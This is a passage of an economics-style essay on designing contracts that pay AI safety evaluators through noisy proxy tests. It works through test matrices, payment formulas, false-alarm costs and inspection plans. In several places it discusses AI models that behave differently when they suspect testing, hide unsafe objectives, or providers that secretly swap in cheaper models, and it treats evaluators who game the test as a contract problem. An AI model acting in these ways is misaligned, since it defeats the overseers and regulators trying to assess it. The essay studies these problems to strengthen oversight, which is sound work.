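Suppose the evaluator investigates slightly more, which shifts the belief behind report k. Its beliefs must still average out to the prior, so the belief behind some other report j has to shift the other way. The resulting change in cost depends on gk − gj, and the change in expected pay depends on the difference between the two reports' lists of expected payments. If the evaluator is already doing as well as it can, these changes cancel for every possible shift. The principal therefore has to create a difference in expected payments equal to gk − gj, but it can create only differences that lie in the column space.

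A common assumption is that the cost of an investigation is proportional to how much it reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For the test with two identical rows, the condition then requires the odds of "safe" against "covertly unsafe" to be the same after every report. If the prior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the odds remain eight to one. The regulator can pay the evaluator to learn whether the model is openly unsafe, and the answer raises or lowers the probabilities of "safe" and "covertly unsafe" in the same proportion.

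Which safety questions a contract can pay for depends on the evaluator's costs as well as the test. In one of Xia's examples, the test gives evidence about the relative likelihood of two states but not about the probability of a third. A contract based on that test can still lead the evaluator to investigate in a way that changes the estimated probability of the third state, because the cheapest way to learn what the contract rewards also reveals information about that state. Similarly, a regulator may get some evidence about covert danger at no extra cost if staff who read transcripts for open misbehaviour cannot help noticing signs of covert danger too.

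### A test that catches one in fifty

Suppose the regulator also searches logs of the model's live use for signs that it checks whether anyone is watching before it misbehaves. The search finds such signs for 2% of covertly unsafe models and never for any other model.

| State | No flag | Flag | Caught in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Openly unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Covertly unsafe | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

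No row is now a sum of multiples of the other two, so the rows are linearly independent and the matrix has "full row rank". By Xia's Corollary 1, a contract can then induce any investigation that the evaluator is able to carry out, for every prior and every cost function in the model, however noisy the test is.

The principal can do this with payments that work like bets on the state. Each bet has an expected value of 1 if the model is in the named state and 0 otherwise. For a bet on "covertly unsafe", the principal pays 50 after a catch in the logs. For a bet on "safe", it pays 1.14 after no flag and charges 0.29 after a flag and 48.9 after a catch. For a bet on "openly unsafe", it pays 1.29 after a flag and charges 0.14 after any other result. By combining these bets, the principal can write a contract as if it could observe the state.

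With only two states, any informative test has full row rank, which is why the problem did not come up earlier. Xia also proves that a test has full row rank if each state has its own most likely result and all the other results are equally likely in that state. Without the second condition, a test can lack full row rank even when each state's most likely result is the correct one. An example adapted from Xia's counterexample is a severity scale with three results, whose rows are roughly (0.59, 0.41, 0) for a safe system, (0.29, 0.41, 0.29) for a mildly unsafe one and (0, 0.41, 0.59) for a severely unsafe one. The middle row is the average of the other two, so the test does not have full row rank.

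### The three parts of every working contract

Xia's Theorem 2 describes all the contracts that induce a given investigation. If E is the test matrix, the payments for report k, listed by test result, are

tk = E⁺gk + z + wk.

Here E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that have none. The term E⁺gk creates the incentive by making the evaluator's expected pay in each state follow the marginal cost of learning. If the test cannot reproduce gk exactly, the part it misses is the same for every report, so it does not affect the evaluator's choices.

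The term z is a bonus or charge that depends only on the test result. As in the two-state case, it doesn't affect the incentive to investigate, but a principal who cannot impose fines needs it to keep payments from going negative. With the bet on "safe" above, the principal has to add at least 48.9 to the payment for every report after a catch.

The terms wk are side bets whose expected value is zero in every state. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025), a companion paper about workers instead of experts, describes a test that gives an uninformative answer half the time and otherwise identifies which of two states holds with probability 0.8. If a contract adds $1 to the evaluator's pay after an informative answer and deducts $1 after an uninformative one, the evaluator breaks even on average in both states, so learning about the state does not change the bet's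 expected value. Full row rank rules out side bets only when the test has no more results than states. Xia writes that it always rules them out, but the test described here has full row rank and still allows one.

### Accuracy is not enough

Proposition 1 in Xia's paper on experts shows that test A can induce every investigation that test B can, for all priors and cost functions, if and only if A's column space contains B's. In other words, each column of B's matrix must be a weighted sum of A's columns, with negative weights allowed.

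Suppose a developer replaces the original two-result test with a far more accurate one, whose rows are (0.99, 0.01), (0.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.01). The column space still consists of the lists (a, b, a), so the new test can induce exactly the same investigations as the old one. The log search can induce more investigations than either, even though it misses 98% of covertly unsafe models. In the companion paper, Xia says the column space captures the directions in which a test moves beliefs, but not how far or how often it moves them. The column space alone does not determine which of two workable tests is cheaper.

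*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) introduced this ordering for a problem in which a principal wants an analyst to report an existing belief honestly. The paper proves that payments based on a noisy experiment can reveal only the probabilities the analyst assigns to the experiment's results. In its example, a drug company has studied what fraction of patients a new drug helps, and a regulator can run one trial on one random patient. The regulator can pay for an honest report of the average fraction the company expects, because that is the probability the company assigns to the trial succeeding, but not for an honest report of how sure the company is. With two trials, it can also elicit the variance of the company's belief.

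### Why nearly equal rows are expensive

Separating similar rows can be expensive. Suppose routine checks have ruled out open danger, one in ten of the remaining models is covertly unsafe, and finding out whether a model is one of them costs $100,000. The cheapest contract using the log search then pays about $123,000 for a report of "safe" if the search flags nothing, and $55 million for a report of "covertly unsafe" if the search catches something.

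Expected pay is only $211,000, compared with $200,000 under a perfect test, because the logs never make a safe model look unsafe and an evaluator who guessed would seldom collect the $55 million prize. But an honest evaluator would collect it in only one job out of 500. Few principals could credibly promise that much, and few evaluators could afford to wait for it. If payments are capped at $1 million, the contract can motivate only about $1,800 worth of work.

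Expected pay rises steeply if the search sometimes flags safe models as unsafe. The next table, calculated with Papireddygari and Waggoner's formula, shows the increase when the chance of catching a covertly unsafe model stays at 2%.

| Chance of incriminating a safe model | Largest payment | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55 million | $211,000 |
| 1% | $110 million | $1.3 million |
| 1.5% | $218 million | $3.5 million |
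| 1.9% | $1.1 billion | $21 million |
| 2% | no contract works | no contract works |

The evaluator's motivation depends on how much more it earns by reporting "covertly unsafe" when the report is true than when it is false. Each dollar of the prize adds to this only the difference between the search's chances of incriminating a covertly unsafe model and a safe one. If the search incriminates 2% of covertly unsafe models, each dollar adds two cents when the search never incriminates a safe model, but only a tenth of a cent when it incriminates 1.9% of safe models. The prize therefore has to grow as the difference shrinks. A guesser's chance of winning does not shrink with the difference, and limited liability prevents the principal from charging guessers when they lose.

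Two rows are exactly equal only if the model's behavior never reveals whether it has the property, so in practice a regulator will probably find contracts unaffordable more often than strictly impossible.

### Looking for blind spots

A principal can check a proposed test before signing a contract.

1. List the states that matter, and split a state in two wherever the principal would act differently in the two cases.
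2. Estimate the test's row for each state.
3. Compare the rows in pairs. If two are equal, the test cannot pay for telling those states apart.
4. Look for rows that are combinations of others, which standard software does by computing the rank. There is always at least one if the test has fewer results than there are states.
5. Merge any states that the test cannot separate and that call for the same decision.

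A test may not let a contract reward an evaluator for identifying a kind of model, even if no other kind has the same row. Suppose a fourth kind of model is intermittently unsafe, with the row (0.55, 0.45), halfway between the rows for safe and openly unsafe models. An evaluator who knows a model is of this kind forecasts a flag with probability 0.45. An evaluator who thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or openly unsafe makes the same forecast, so any contract based on this test pays the two equally well.

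Repeating the test solves this problem if the repetitions are independent given the state. The evaluator who knows the model is intermittently unsafe assigns a probability of 0.20 to two flags in two runs, while the unsure evaluator assigns 0.33. Azrieli and colleagues prove that if there are n states and no two rows are equal, n − 1 independent repetitions are enough to elicit everything the evaluator believes about the state. But equal rows remain equal however many times the test is run, so the principal then needs a different kind of test.

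Estimating the rows is the hard step. A principal can estimate the row for openly unsafe models by running the test on systems with known faults, but the row for covertly unsafe models depends on the scarce purpose-built models mentioned earlier. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites several groups that have trained models with hidden objectives, behaviours or knowledge. It also describes a model that adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code to mark suspected evaluations. These hints label individual cases, even when the model never mentions a test.

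A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may also behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A safe model might then fail the test, and the estimate of its row would be wrong in the opposite direction. A study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activations, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. A proxy test that included such an adjustment could have quite different rows for safe and covertly unsafe models, but it would require access to the model's internals.

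*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said so often that it suspected it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator could see this problem in the transcripts, but it would get no such warning from a model that kept its suspicions to itself.

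Small differences between rows are also hard to measure. Distinguishing a 2% catch rate from a 1% one takes roughly 2,300 models of each kind at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing one purpose-built model repeatedly is not enough, because the row describes the whole class of covertly unsafe models, including those whose unsafe behavior is hidden in other ways. Yet in the example, an error of one percentage point in the safe row changes expected pay by a factor of six.

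### States that nobody has listed

The procedure starts with a list of states, but the failures that most worry regulators may be ones nobody has thought of, which can't be listed. This is a serious objection to using Xia's model for AI safety, though it weakens some results more than others.

The impossibility results still hold when states are added to the list. Two states with equal rows keep those rows in a longer list, so a regulator who has found one such pair knows that no contract based on the test can pay an evaluator to distinguish them. The guarantee in Corollary 1 can fail when the list grows. A test with three results can have at most three independent rows, so the log search loses its full row rank as soon as someone adds a fourth state. A claim that a contract can induce any investigation therefore depends on which states are listed.

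Adding a state called "unsafe in some other way" helps less than it seems to. Its row is an average over undescribed failures, weighted by unknown probabilities. An evaluator who finds a specific failure will predict the test result from that failure, not the average, and so may earn more by reporting "safe".

The principal can avoid part of the difficulty by paying for forecasts of the test result, since the two-outcome contract in the previous section needs no list of states to set the ratio of its prizes. Suppose the evaluator discovers that a model misbehaves only in Portuguese, which nobody had anticipated. If the disguised scenarios include Portuguese conversations, the evaluator now expects more flags and can profit by betting on them. If the scenarios are all in English, the discovery earns the evaluator nothing under the contract. Azrieli and colleagues show that when the list of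 possible states is infinite, no finite amount of test data lets the principal elicit everything the evaluator believes. The principal can still elicit averages, such as the expected share of disguised scenarios in which the model will misbehave.

Another approach is to let the evaluator extend the list. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) is about a decision maker who cannot describe some contingencies and an expert who can, but who may prefer to keep quiet. In the paper's example, an investor who doesn't know that exchange rates matter chooses an asset worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would switch to a plan worth 5 to the investor and 1 to the broker, so the broker says nothing. Piermont has the investor commit to the original choice unless the broker agrees to replace it. The investor then has to offer a plan that leaves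 the broker no worse off, and the best such plan is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker. They repeat this until the broker rejects a proposal or has nothing new to reveal. Piermont proves that any scheme that secures full disclosure is equivalent to one of this kind.

*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) uses a more direct method, in which payments rise with how much awareness an agent reports. It also discusses a procurement model by Herweg and Schmidt in which contractors can point out design flaws and an industry expert verifies the cost of fixing them.

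An evaluation contract could borrow Piermont's rule by letting the evaluator propose new states during the work, with the old terms in force unless the evaluator accepts new ones. But Piermont's expert already knows about the extra contingencies, whereas an evaluator has to spend money to discover them. Once the evaluator describes a new failure, the principal can pay for further work on it only if the test responds differently to that failure than to a safe system. Describing the failure adds a row to the matrix, but if that row matches the one for safe systems, the principal also needs a test with another column.

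## Choosing and improving the proxy test

Two tests that can pay for the same investigation may do so at very different prices. In the two-state case, the price follows from the smallest payments of the pay-if-correct contract. An honest evaluator's expected pay is

W = c[2h(1 − f) + h(1 − h)q/(1 − q) + f(1 − f)(1 − q)/q] / (h − f),

with c, q, h and f defined as before.

### What each kind of error costs

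The table gives W for c = 10, with money in units of $10,000. The figures come from the formula, not from a published study.

| Hit rate h | False alarm rate f | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 35.0 | 72.3 | 544.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40.3 | 102.3 | 851.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 23.0 | 47.0 | 317.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

When one system in ten is unsafe, removing every miss from the test in the top row cuts expected pay from 72.3 to 47.0. Removing every false alarm instead cuts it to 20.3, almost as low as with a perfect test. When one system in a hundred is unsafe, expected pay is 317.0 after removing every miss and 20.0 after removing every false alarm. The two improvements are worth the same only when safe and unsafe systems are equally common.

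When failures are rare, false alarms raise the cost far more than misses do. A confirmed "unsafe" has to earn a large prize, because even a diligent evaluator will find danger in only a fraction q of jobs. Each false alarm lets an evaluator who wrote "unsafe" without looking win that prize, and because most systems are safe, a guesser has many chances to win this way. A miss deprives an honest evaluator of the prize, but the principal can make up for that by raising it, since a risk-neutral evaluator cares only about the average payment.

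Even a low false alarm rate can be expensive. Suppose h = 0.7, f = 0.01 and q = 0.01. In a thousand systems, the test raises about seven true flags and ten false ones, and expected pay is 34.3 instead of 20. When failures and false alarms are both rare, expected pay is roughly c × (2 + false alarms per true flag).

A safety team deciding whether to release a system has good reason to set a low threshold for flagging it, since missing a dangerous system is worse than examining a harmless one twice. When the test is used to pay an evaluator, a higher threshold is usually cheaper. The principal can run the test once and apply the low threshold to the release decision and the higher one to the evaluator's pay.

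### Ranking tests without knowing q

Xia uses the two tests in the top rows of the table to introduce the problem of choosing a test. The second catches more unsafe systems but raises more false alarms. Statisticians usually compare tests with Blackwell's order, which ranks test A above test B if adding random noise to A's results can reproduce B's. A is then at least as good as B for every decision.

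Blackwell's order cannot rank these two tests because neither can be reproduced by adding noise to the other. If a principal ran the first test and then flagged two in seven of the unflagged systems at random, the false alarm rate would match the second test's 0.5, but the hit rate would rise only to 0.786, below the second test's 0.8.

Yet Xia shows that the first test makes any investigation cheaper to buy, whatever the prior and the evaluator's costs. An evaluator will investigate only if a correct report earns more than a wrong one. With a noisy test, a contract that creates this gap also sometimes pays for wrong reports, and the evaluator receives those payments as rent.

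Suppose the principal wants a correct report to earn $1 more than a wrong one when the system is unsafe, and the same as a wrong one when it is safe. With the first test, a wrong "unsafe" report must earn about $0.53 on average and a wrong "safe" report about $0.23. With the second test, the amounts are $0.83 and $0.33. If the $1 gap applies to safe systems instead, the first test again requires smaller payments for both kinds of wrong report, though one is smaller by less than a cent.

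Xia's Proposition 4 extends this to any two tests with two results each. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability on an unsafe system divided by its probability on a safe one: h/f for a flag and (1 − h)/(1 − f) for no flag. One test is always at least as cheap as another if and only if the difference between its two ratios is at least as large, and the same is true of the reciprocals of the ratios. Written in terms of h and f, the two differences are

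(h − f)/[f(1 − f)] and (h − f)/[h(1 − h)].

Both equal 1.90 for the first test. For the second test they are 1.20 and 1.88, so the first test is better on both, though only by 0.02 on the latter.

The formula for W contains the reciprocals of these two differences, the first multiplied by (1 − q)/q and the second by q/(1 − q). A principal who thinks failures are rare should therefore look mainly at the first difference. The remaining term in W cannot change the ranking. If x stands for h(1 − f)/(h − f), then x(x − 1) equals the product of the two reciprocals, so x falls when they fall. The test without misses and the test without false alarms each do better on one of the differences, and which test is cheaper depends on whether q is above or below one half.

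For tests with more states or results, Xia gives a sufficient condition for one test to be at least as good as another. A test's conic span is the set of all lists of expected payments, one for each state, that the principal can create without fines. By Proposition 3, if the first test's conic span contains the second's, the principal can use the first test to buy every investigation at no greater cost, because it lets her create every list that the second does.

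Xia's companion paper on paying workers states an equivalent condition in terms of beliefs. Given the same prior, the range of beliefs that one test's results can produce must contain the other test's range. The condition therefore concerns how far a test can move beliefs, not how often it does.

Two tests from the companion paper illustrate this. The first, like the test in the top row, always gives an answer and is right 70% of the time. The second, from the side-bet example, is uninformative half the time and otherwise right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, someone guessing the state from a single result would be right 70% of the time with the first test and 65% with the second. But from the same odds, the second test can move beliefs to 0.2 or 0.8, whereas the first reaches only 0.3 or 0.7, so paying an evaluator based on the second costs less. With q = 0.1 and c = 10, the cheapest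 pay-if-correct contract has an expected pay of 45.6 using the second test and 72.3 using the first.

The third test replaces the useless answers with weak ones that are right 60% of the time. This doesn't save the principal anything, because the cheapest contract pays only after strong answers.

The drawback of the half-silent test is that an honest evaluator gets paid only 40% of the time and the largest payment rises from 183 to 274. In the companion paper, Xia shows that the frequency of informative results matters again when workers dislike risk or their payments are capped.

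The conic span condition is sufficient but not necessary for one test to always be cheaper than another. In the two-test example, starting from even odds, the first test moves the belief to 0.3 or 0.7, and the second moves it to 0.29 or 0.62. Neither range contains the other, yet the first test is always cheaper.

Proposition 2 gives the smallest expected pay itself, which Xia calls the indirect cost of information. The principal starts with a contract that gives the right incentives and leaves no rent, using fines where necessary. For each test result, the principal then raises the payments for all reports by the same amount until the lowest is zero. The indirect cost is

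κ = C + the average of these increases,

where C is the evaluator's own cost and the average weights each increase by the probability of the result. In the worked example both increases are 62.3, which brings a cost of 10 to 72.3.

Xia states this for any test with full row rank, but when a test has more results than states, the principal can lower the cost further with the side bets described earlier. For the half-silent test, the same method gives a cost of 67.6, but the minimum is 45.6. To find the minimum in such cases, the principal has to solve a linear program. Xia also notes that the indirect cost does not necessarily fall when the principal asks for a less informative investigation.

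### Paying evaluators and paying developers

A test that a regulator already uses to reward developers for building safe systems may be a poor choice for paying evaluators.

Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb summarise it, a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. Holmstrom acknowledged that this result does not show how valuable a signal is. The result also assumes a worker who dislikes risk. If the evaluator is risk-neutral, the weak answers in the example above are worth nothing to the principal, even though they affect the likelihood ratio.

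The companion paper proves that the conic span condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the worker is risk-neutral. With two states and two results, the condition is the same as Blackwell's order, so neither of Xia's two tests is always better for paying workers.

A formula from Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, shows how the ranking can reverse. Their client wants an AI provider to use an expensive model and not secretly substitute a cheap one. If the expensive model costs b more, the lowest expected pay is

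b / (1 − FP/TP),

where TP is the chance that the expensive model earns the payment and FP is the chance that the cheap one does.

Now suppose a developer can spend c to make an unsafe system safe, and the regulator pays when the test raises no flag. The regulator then needs to pay 1.75c on average with Xia's first test and 1.67c with the second, so the second test is better for this job. If the regulator instead hired a laboratory to build a misbehaving model and paid when the test flagged the model, the average payment would be 1.75c with the first test and 2.67c with the second.

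In each of these jobs, payment follows only one of the possible test results, so only one likelihood ratio matters. Both ratios matter when paying an evaluator, who needs a reason to report either finding.

Saig and colleagues also show that minimising the largest payment requires a different statistical test from minimising expected pay. Evaluation contracts involve a similar conflict. With q = 0.01 and the test in the top row, the largest payment is 1,758. Removing all misses reduces it to 1,000, while removing all false alarms reduces it only to 1,433. A regulator with a strict limit on any single payment therefore has more reason to worry about misses than one concerned only with expected pay.

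The need for honest reporting can also complicate the choice of signals. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) study an agent who must work to produce a project and announce honestly when it is ready. Whether a signal belongs in that agent's contract depends on how severe the incentive problem is, as well as on whether the signal is informative. Xia's evaluator is easier to deal with, because the principal doesn't have to pay extra for honesty.

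### When to buy accuracy

A better test usually costs more to build or run. Xia leaves for future work the trade-off between the cost of the test and the cost of the incentives, but in the two-state case a principal can add the two costs.

Because W is proportional to c, a more accurate test saves the most when the investigation is expensive. Removing the false alarms from the top-row test saves 5.2c when q = 0.1 and 52.4c when q = 0.01. For a $100,000 investigation, this is $520,000 or $5.2 million. For a $5,000 routine check, the saving at q = 0.1 is only $26,000, and the regulator may do better to keep the crude test and pay more. The regulator can also spread development costs across jobs. At q = 0.1, a test that cost $2 million to develop would pay for itself after four $100,000 investigations, provided that it stayed accurate.

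No test can bring expected pay below 2c, so improving the test eventually stops being worthwhile. Similarly, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from a more precise signal can fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens.

The simplest way to buy accuracy is to run the same test several times. Suppose the runs err independently given the safety state, and each costs 5. The cheapest contract pays for a "safe" report only if no run flags the system, and for an "unsafe" report only if every run does. For the top-row test with q = 0.1, this gives:

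| Runs | Expected pay | Pay plus testing | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3 | 77.3 | 183 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 216 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 42.3 | 296 |
| 4 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 419 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 46.3 | 596 |

Three runs are best at this price. Expected pay depends heavily on how the principal combines the results. With two runs, it rises to 78.8 if the principal treats the system as flagged when either run flags it, which is worse than running the test once. It is 41.4 if both runs must flag the system, and the 38.0 in the table if the principal pays nothing when the runs disagree.

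These savings depend on the runs being independent. If the model recognises the scenarios in every run, repeating the test only adds cost, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of test. A principal who can't find one may instead be able to include cases with known answers among the evaluator's jobs.

Rent is a transfer to the evaluator and may help keep a good one in business, whereas testing uses up real resources, so a principal that cares about more than its own budget has a reason to prefer a cruder test. But a better test also gives the principal more information of its own. If the probability of danger starts at q = 0.1, a flag from the top-row test raises it only to 0.21, while a flag from a test without false alarms raises it to 1. As the test improves, the evaluator has less left to discover, so the principal should compare the price of the investigation with what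 it would reveal beyond the test result.

### Inspecting in two stages

The principal does not have to run the full test on every job. Holmstrom pointed out in 1979 that an owner could save money by gathering extra information only after bad outcomes, or by deciding at random whether to gather it.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out such contracts for a client whose AI provider may secretly use a cheaper model. The client first sees a free, coarse signal, such as the length of an answer. The contract specifies which signals will lead the client to inspect further, at a cost, and what the client will pay the provider in each case.

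For a given inspection plan, a linear program finds the cheapest payments, but the number of plans doubles with each additional signal. Saig and colleagues assume that better results are relatively more likely from costlier models, and find efficient algorithms for two cases. In the first, either the number of models or the number of evaluation results is fixed. In the second, the two evaluations are independent for any given model and the client wants the most expensive model. In this second case, some optimal contract pays for at most one signal and one inspection outcome.

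In general, the problem is NP-hard, even if the client would accept a contract within some constant factor of the best. The proof constructs a case in which the client can expose each way of cheating by inspecting either of two signals. The client then needs to find the smallest set of signals that exposes every way of cheating, which is a well-known hard problem.

An evaluation contract is small enough to avoid this difficulty. The first signal combines the evaluator's report and the first test result. It has only four possible values, so the principal can compare all sixteen inspection plans. The next table shows four of these plans, using the top-row test with q = 0.1, independent runs and a cost of 5 per run.

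| When the principal runs the test again | Runs per job | Expected pay | Pay plus testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 72.3 | 77.3 |
| Whenever the report and first result agree | 1.70 | 38.0 | 46.5 |
| Only after a "safe" report and no flag | 1.63 | 63.8 | 71.9 |
| Only after an "unsafe" report and a flag | 1.07 | 40.2 | 45.5 |

The last plan achieves nearly all of the saving with one extra run in every fourteen jobs. It works because the second run removes many false alarms just before the principal would pay the large prize. The evaluator can also trust the principal to do the second run, because it saves the principal money. The prize is 232 and an honest report fails the second run 30% of the time, so a run that costs 5 saves about 70 in prize money on average.

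The client can also inspect at random. Saig and colleagues find that if the client can commit to any probability of inspection, there may be no best contract, because the client can keep lowering the probability and raising the payments made after an inspection.

The same method would work on a risk-neutral evaluator. Suppose a perfect audit costs 500. If the regulator audits one job in fifty and pays the evaluator nothing on the others, it spends an average of 10 per job on audits and 20 on pay. This is much cheaper than using the crude test, but it requires a prize of $50 million for a confirmed "unsafe". If the prize is capped at $10 million, the regulator must audit one job in ten, and the total cost per job rises from 30 to 70.

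Saig and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule out vanishingly rare inspections. Under the first, the client cannot commit to an inspection probability, so it will inspect at random only if it expects to do equally well whether or not it inspects. Under the second, inspection can only reduce the payment. Under either restriction, an optimal contract exists, and random inspection never costs more than the best fixed plan and sometimes costs less.

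In an experiment with data from AlpacaEval, a question-answering benchmark, the provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. Under the best adaptive contract, the client inspected answers of up to 250 characters and paid $0.47 for each one that human judges preferred to a reference answer. The client paid $0.03 for each longer answer without inspecting it. Assuming that an answer better than the reference was worth $2, the client gained an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without adaptive inspection.

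A second experiment used SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software bugs, with two initial tests and up to eight more. When inspection was cheap, the best contract called for it after the model passed both initial tests. At a higher price it called for inspection after two failures, and when the price rose further it called for none. When Saig and colleagues also varied the number of tests, three initial tests and seventeen further ones were best.

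The method of searching over inspection plans carries over to evaluators, but the measured savings do not, because a provider who switches to a better model changes the test results, while an evaluator who works harder changes only how well the report predicts those results.

### Judging a whole record

A regulator that hires the same evaluator repeatedly can base pay on a record of reports and test results. It then has to decide what happens if the relationship ends early.

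*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that such contracts can easily fail when an AI provider's client can leave at any time. If the provider earns a bonus only for a spotless record, and the client leaves after the first failure, the final record always contains a failure. The provider therefore never collects the bonus and does better with the cheap model. Paying for each success can also fail if the client leaves after the first success, because the provider then receives a single payment whichever model it uses. A regulator would create the first problem if it promised an evaluator a bonus for perfect agreement with the test but dismissed the evaluator at the first disagreement.

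Velasevic and colleagues look for the contract with the smallest maximum payment that works for every stopping rule in a given class. The contract pays a fixed sum B if the record is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. For a given stopping rule, the sum required is the provider's expected saving from cheating divided by the total variation distance between the two distributions of records, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. B is the largest such sum over all the stopping rules in the class. An algorithm finds the rule that requires the largest sum by working backwards from the last possible date, without listing every rule. For independent pass-or-fail results, each search takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the record's maximum length.

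The client can be more lenient by withholding payment only if the record is more than 1/α times as likely under the cheap model. An honest provider then loses the payment with probability at most α, no matter when the client stops. The contract with the smallest B sets α = 1, which gives an honest provider no useful protection.

If the client doesn't know how often each model succeeds, it can use an audit that works like a series of bets. The audit starts with a balance of 1. Before each result, the client chooses a stake λ, and after seeing the quality score s it multiplies the balance by

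1 + λ(s₀ − s),

where s₀ is the promised average quality. Poor results make the balance grow, and the client withholds payment if it exceeds 1/α. A provider that keeps its promise has the same protection as before. In a test with data on Claude Opus 4.1 and the cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the right stake reproduced the optimal contract exactly, and nearby stakes cost only slightly more.

If an evaluator's quality score only counts how often its reports agree with the test, the regulator would take a long time to tell honest work from guessing. With the top-row test and q = 0.1, an honest evaluator's reports agree with the test 70% of the time, while always writing "safe" achieves 66%. The regulator can do better by scoring each job with the unequal payments from the pay-if-correct contract, which average 72.3 for honest work and 62.3 for guessing.

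Even with the full likelihood ratio, evidence accumulates slowly. A guesser might write "unsafe" on a random tenth of jobs to make the record look natural. With the top-row test, an honest evaluator would need to complete about 100 jobs before the average log-likelihood ratio corresponded to odds of twenty to one against such guessing. Without false alarms, about 16 jobs would be enough. Few AI evaluators are likely to complete 100 comparable jobs for one regulator, so improving the test may be the only practical way to learn much from the record.

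The theorem compares the promised policy with only one alternative, but an evaluator has other ways to shirk. It could, for example, work carefully until its record was strong enough to withstand some bad reports, and then start guessing. Velasevic and colleagues found that a contract designed against one cheaper Claude model also deterred the provider from using any of the others on a public leaderboard, but they show that this isn't guaranteed in general.

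## When the evaluator studies the test instead of the system

A pay-if-correct contract pays an evaluator for agreeing with the proxy test's result. The evaluator can do this by finding out whether the system is safe or by predicting what the test will show. In the worked example, where q = 0.1, h = 0.7, f = 0.3 and an investigation costs 10 (in units of $10,000), predicting the test can pay much better than investigating the system.

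### Knowing the result in advance

An honest evaluator in that example earns 72.3 on average and keeps 62.3 after paying for the work. Suppose another evaluator knows the test result before it reports. It writes "safe" when there will be no flag, which is 66% of the time, and "unsafe" when there will be one. It never goes unpaid, so it earns

0.66 × 94.4 + 0.34 × 183.3 = 124.7.

Predicting the test is therefore more profitable for the evaluator than investigating honestly whenever the prediction costs less than 62.3, which is six times the cost of an honest investigation. The principal gets nothing for the money, because the report only repeats a result the principal was about to see anyway.

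An evaluator might learn in advance what the test will contain from a leak, from staff who once worked on it, or from a protocol so detailed that anyone can run a copy. Schools have the same problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who sought a better performance rating by giving students answers to questions on a statewide test.

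The cheapest contract fails even if only a few test results leak to the evaluator in advance. An evaluator that learns the result in one job out of ten, at no cost, and guesses in the rest earns 68.6, more than the 62.3 an honest evaluator keeps. The principal can make honest work pay at least as well by multiplying both payments by about 2.65, which raises expected pay to 192. But if the evaluator learns the result in more than 16% of jobs, no contract based on this test can make honest work the better choice, because larger payments then increase the earnings from advance knowledge more than the earnings from honest work.

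Foresight is this valuable only because the test is noisy. With a perfect test, knowing the result is the same as knowing whether the system is safe. If the test still misses three unsafe systems in ten but raises no false alarms, foresight is worth buying for the evaluator only if it costs less than 10.3, hardly more than the investigation. A principal who removes false alarms to save on pay therefore also makes the contract much harder to cheat.

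### What goes wrong and how it shows

The failed assumption is that, given whether the system is safe, the evaluator's errors are independent of the test's. An evaluator who can predict the test's result will also report "unsafe" when the test raises a false alarm on a safe system.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an evaluator runs its own version of the principal's test and reports the result. If its version errs independently of the principal's, expected pay rises by 4 over guessing, which is reasonable for weak but real evidence. If its version repeats every error, expected pay rises by 62.3, compared with 10 for knowing the truth. The evaluator's version has to reproduce the principal's result, errors included, in only about one job in ten to raise expected pay as much as knowing the truth would. An honest firm choosing between two methods would therefore earn more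 from the one that resembles the test.

The principal can look for this in the record. If the test is right more often than not on both safe and unsafe systems, an evaluator whose errors are independent of it can agree with it in at most

(1 − q)(1 − f) + qh

of its jobs. Here that is 70%, even for an evaluator that always knows the truth. Such an evaluator would agree with the test nine times running only 4% of the time, so an unbroken run of nine should make the principal suspicious.

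Agreement above the ceiling could also mean that the principal has underestimated the test's quality. A second test of the same quality, which uses another method and doesn't affect the evaluator's pay, helps to tell the two explanations apart. An honest evaluator will agree with both tests about equally often, while one that predicts the paid test's results will agree with that test every time and with the other only 58% of the time.

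A careful cheat would sometimes disagree on purpose, but to pass every statistical check it would have to reproduce the whole honest pattern, including a "safe" report alongside a flag in 27% of jobs. Its expected pay would then fall to 72.3, the same as an honest evaluator's, and its only gain would be the 10 it saved by not investigating. A principal who checks the full pattern can therefore cut the break-even price of foresight from 62.3 to 10. However, checking the full pattern requires a long record, which most AI evaluators will not have.

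### Keeping the result unpredictable

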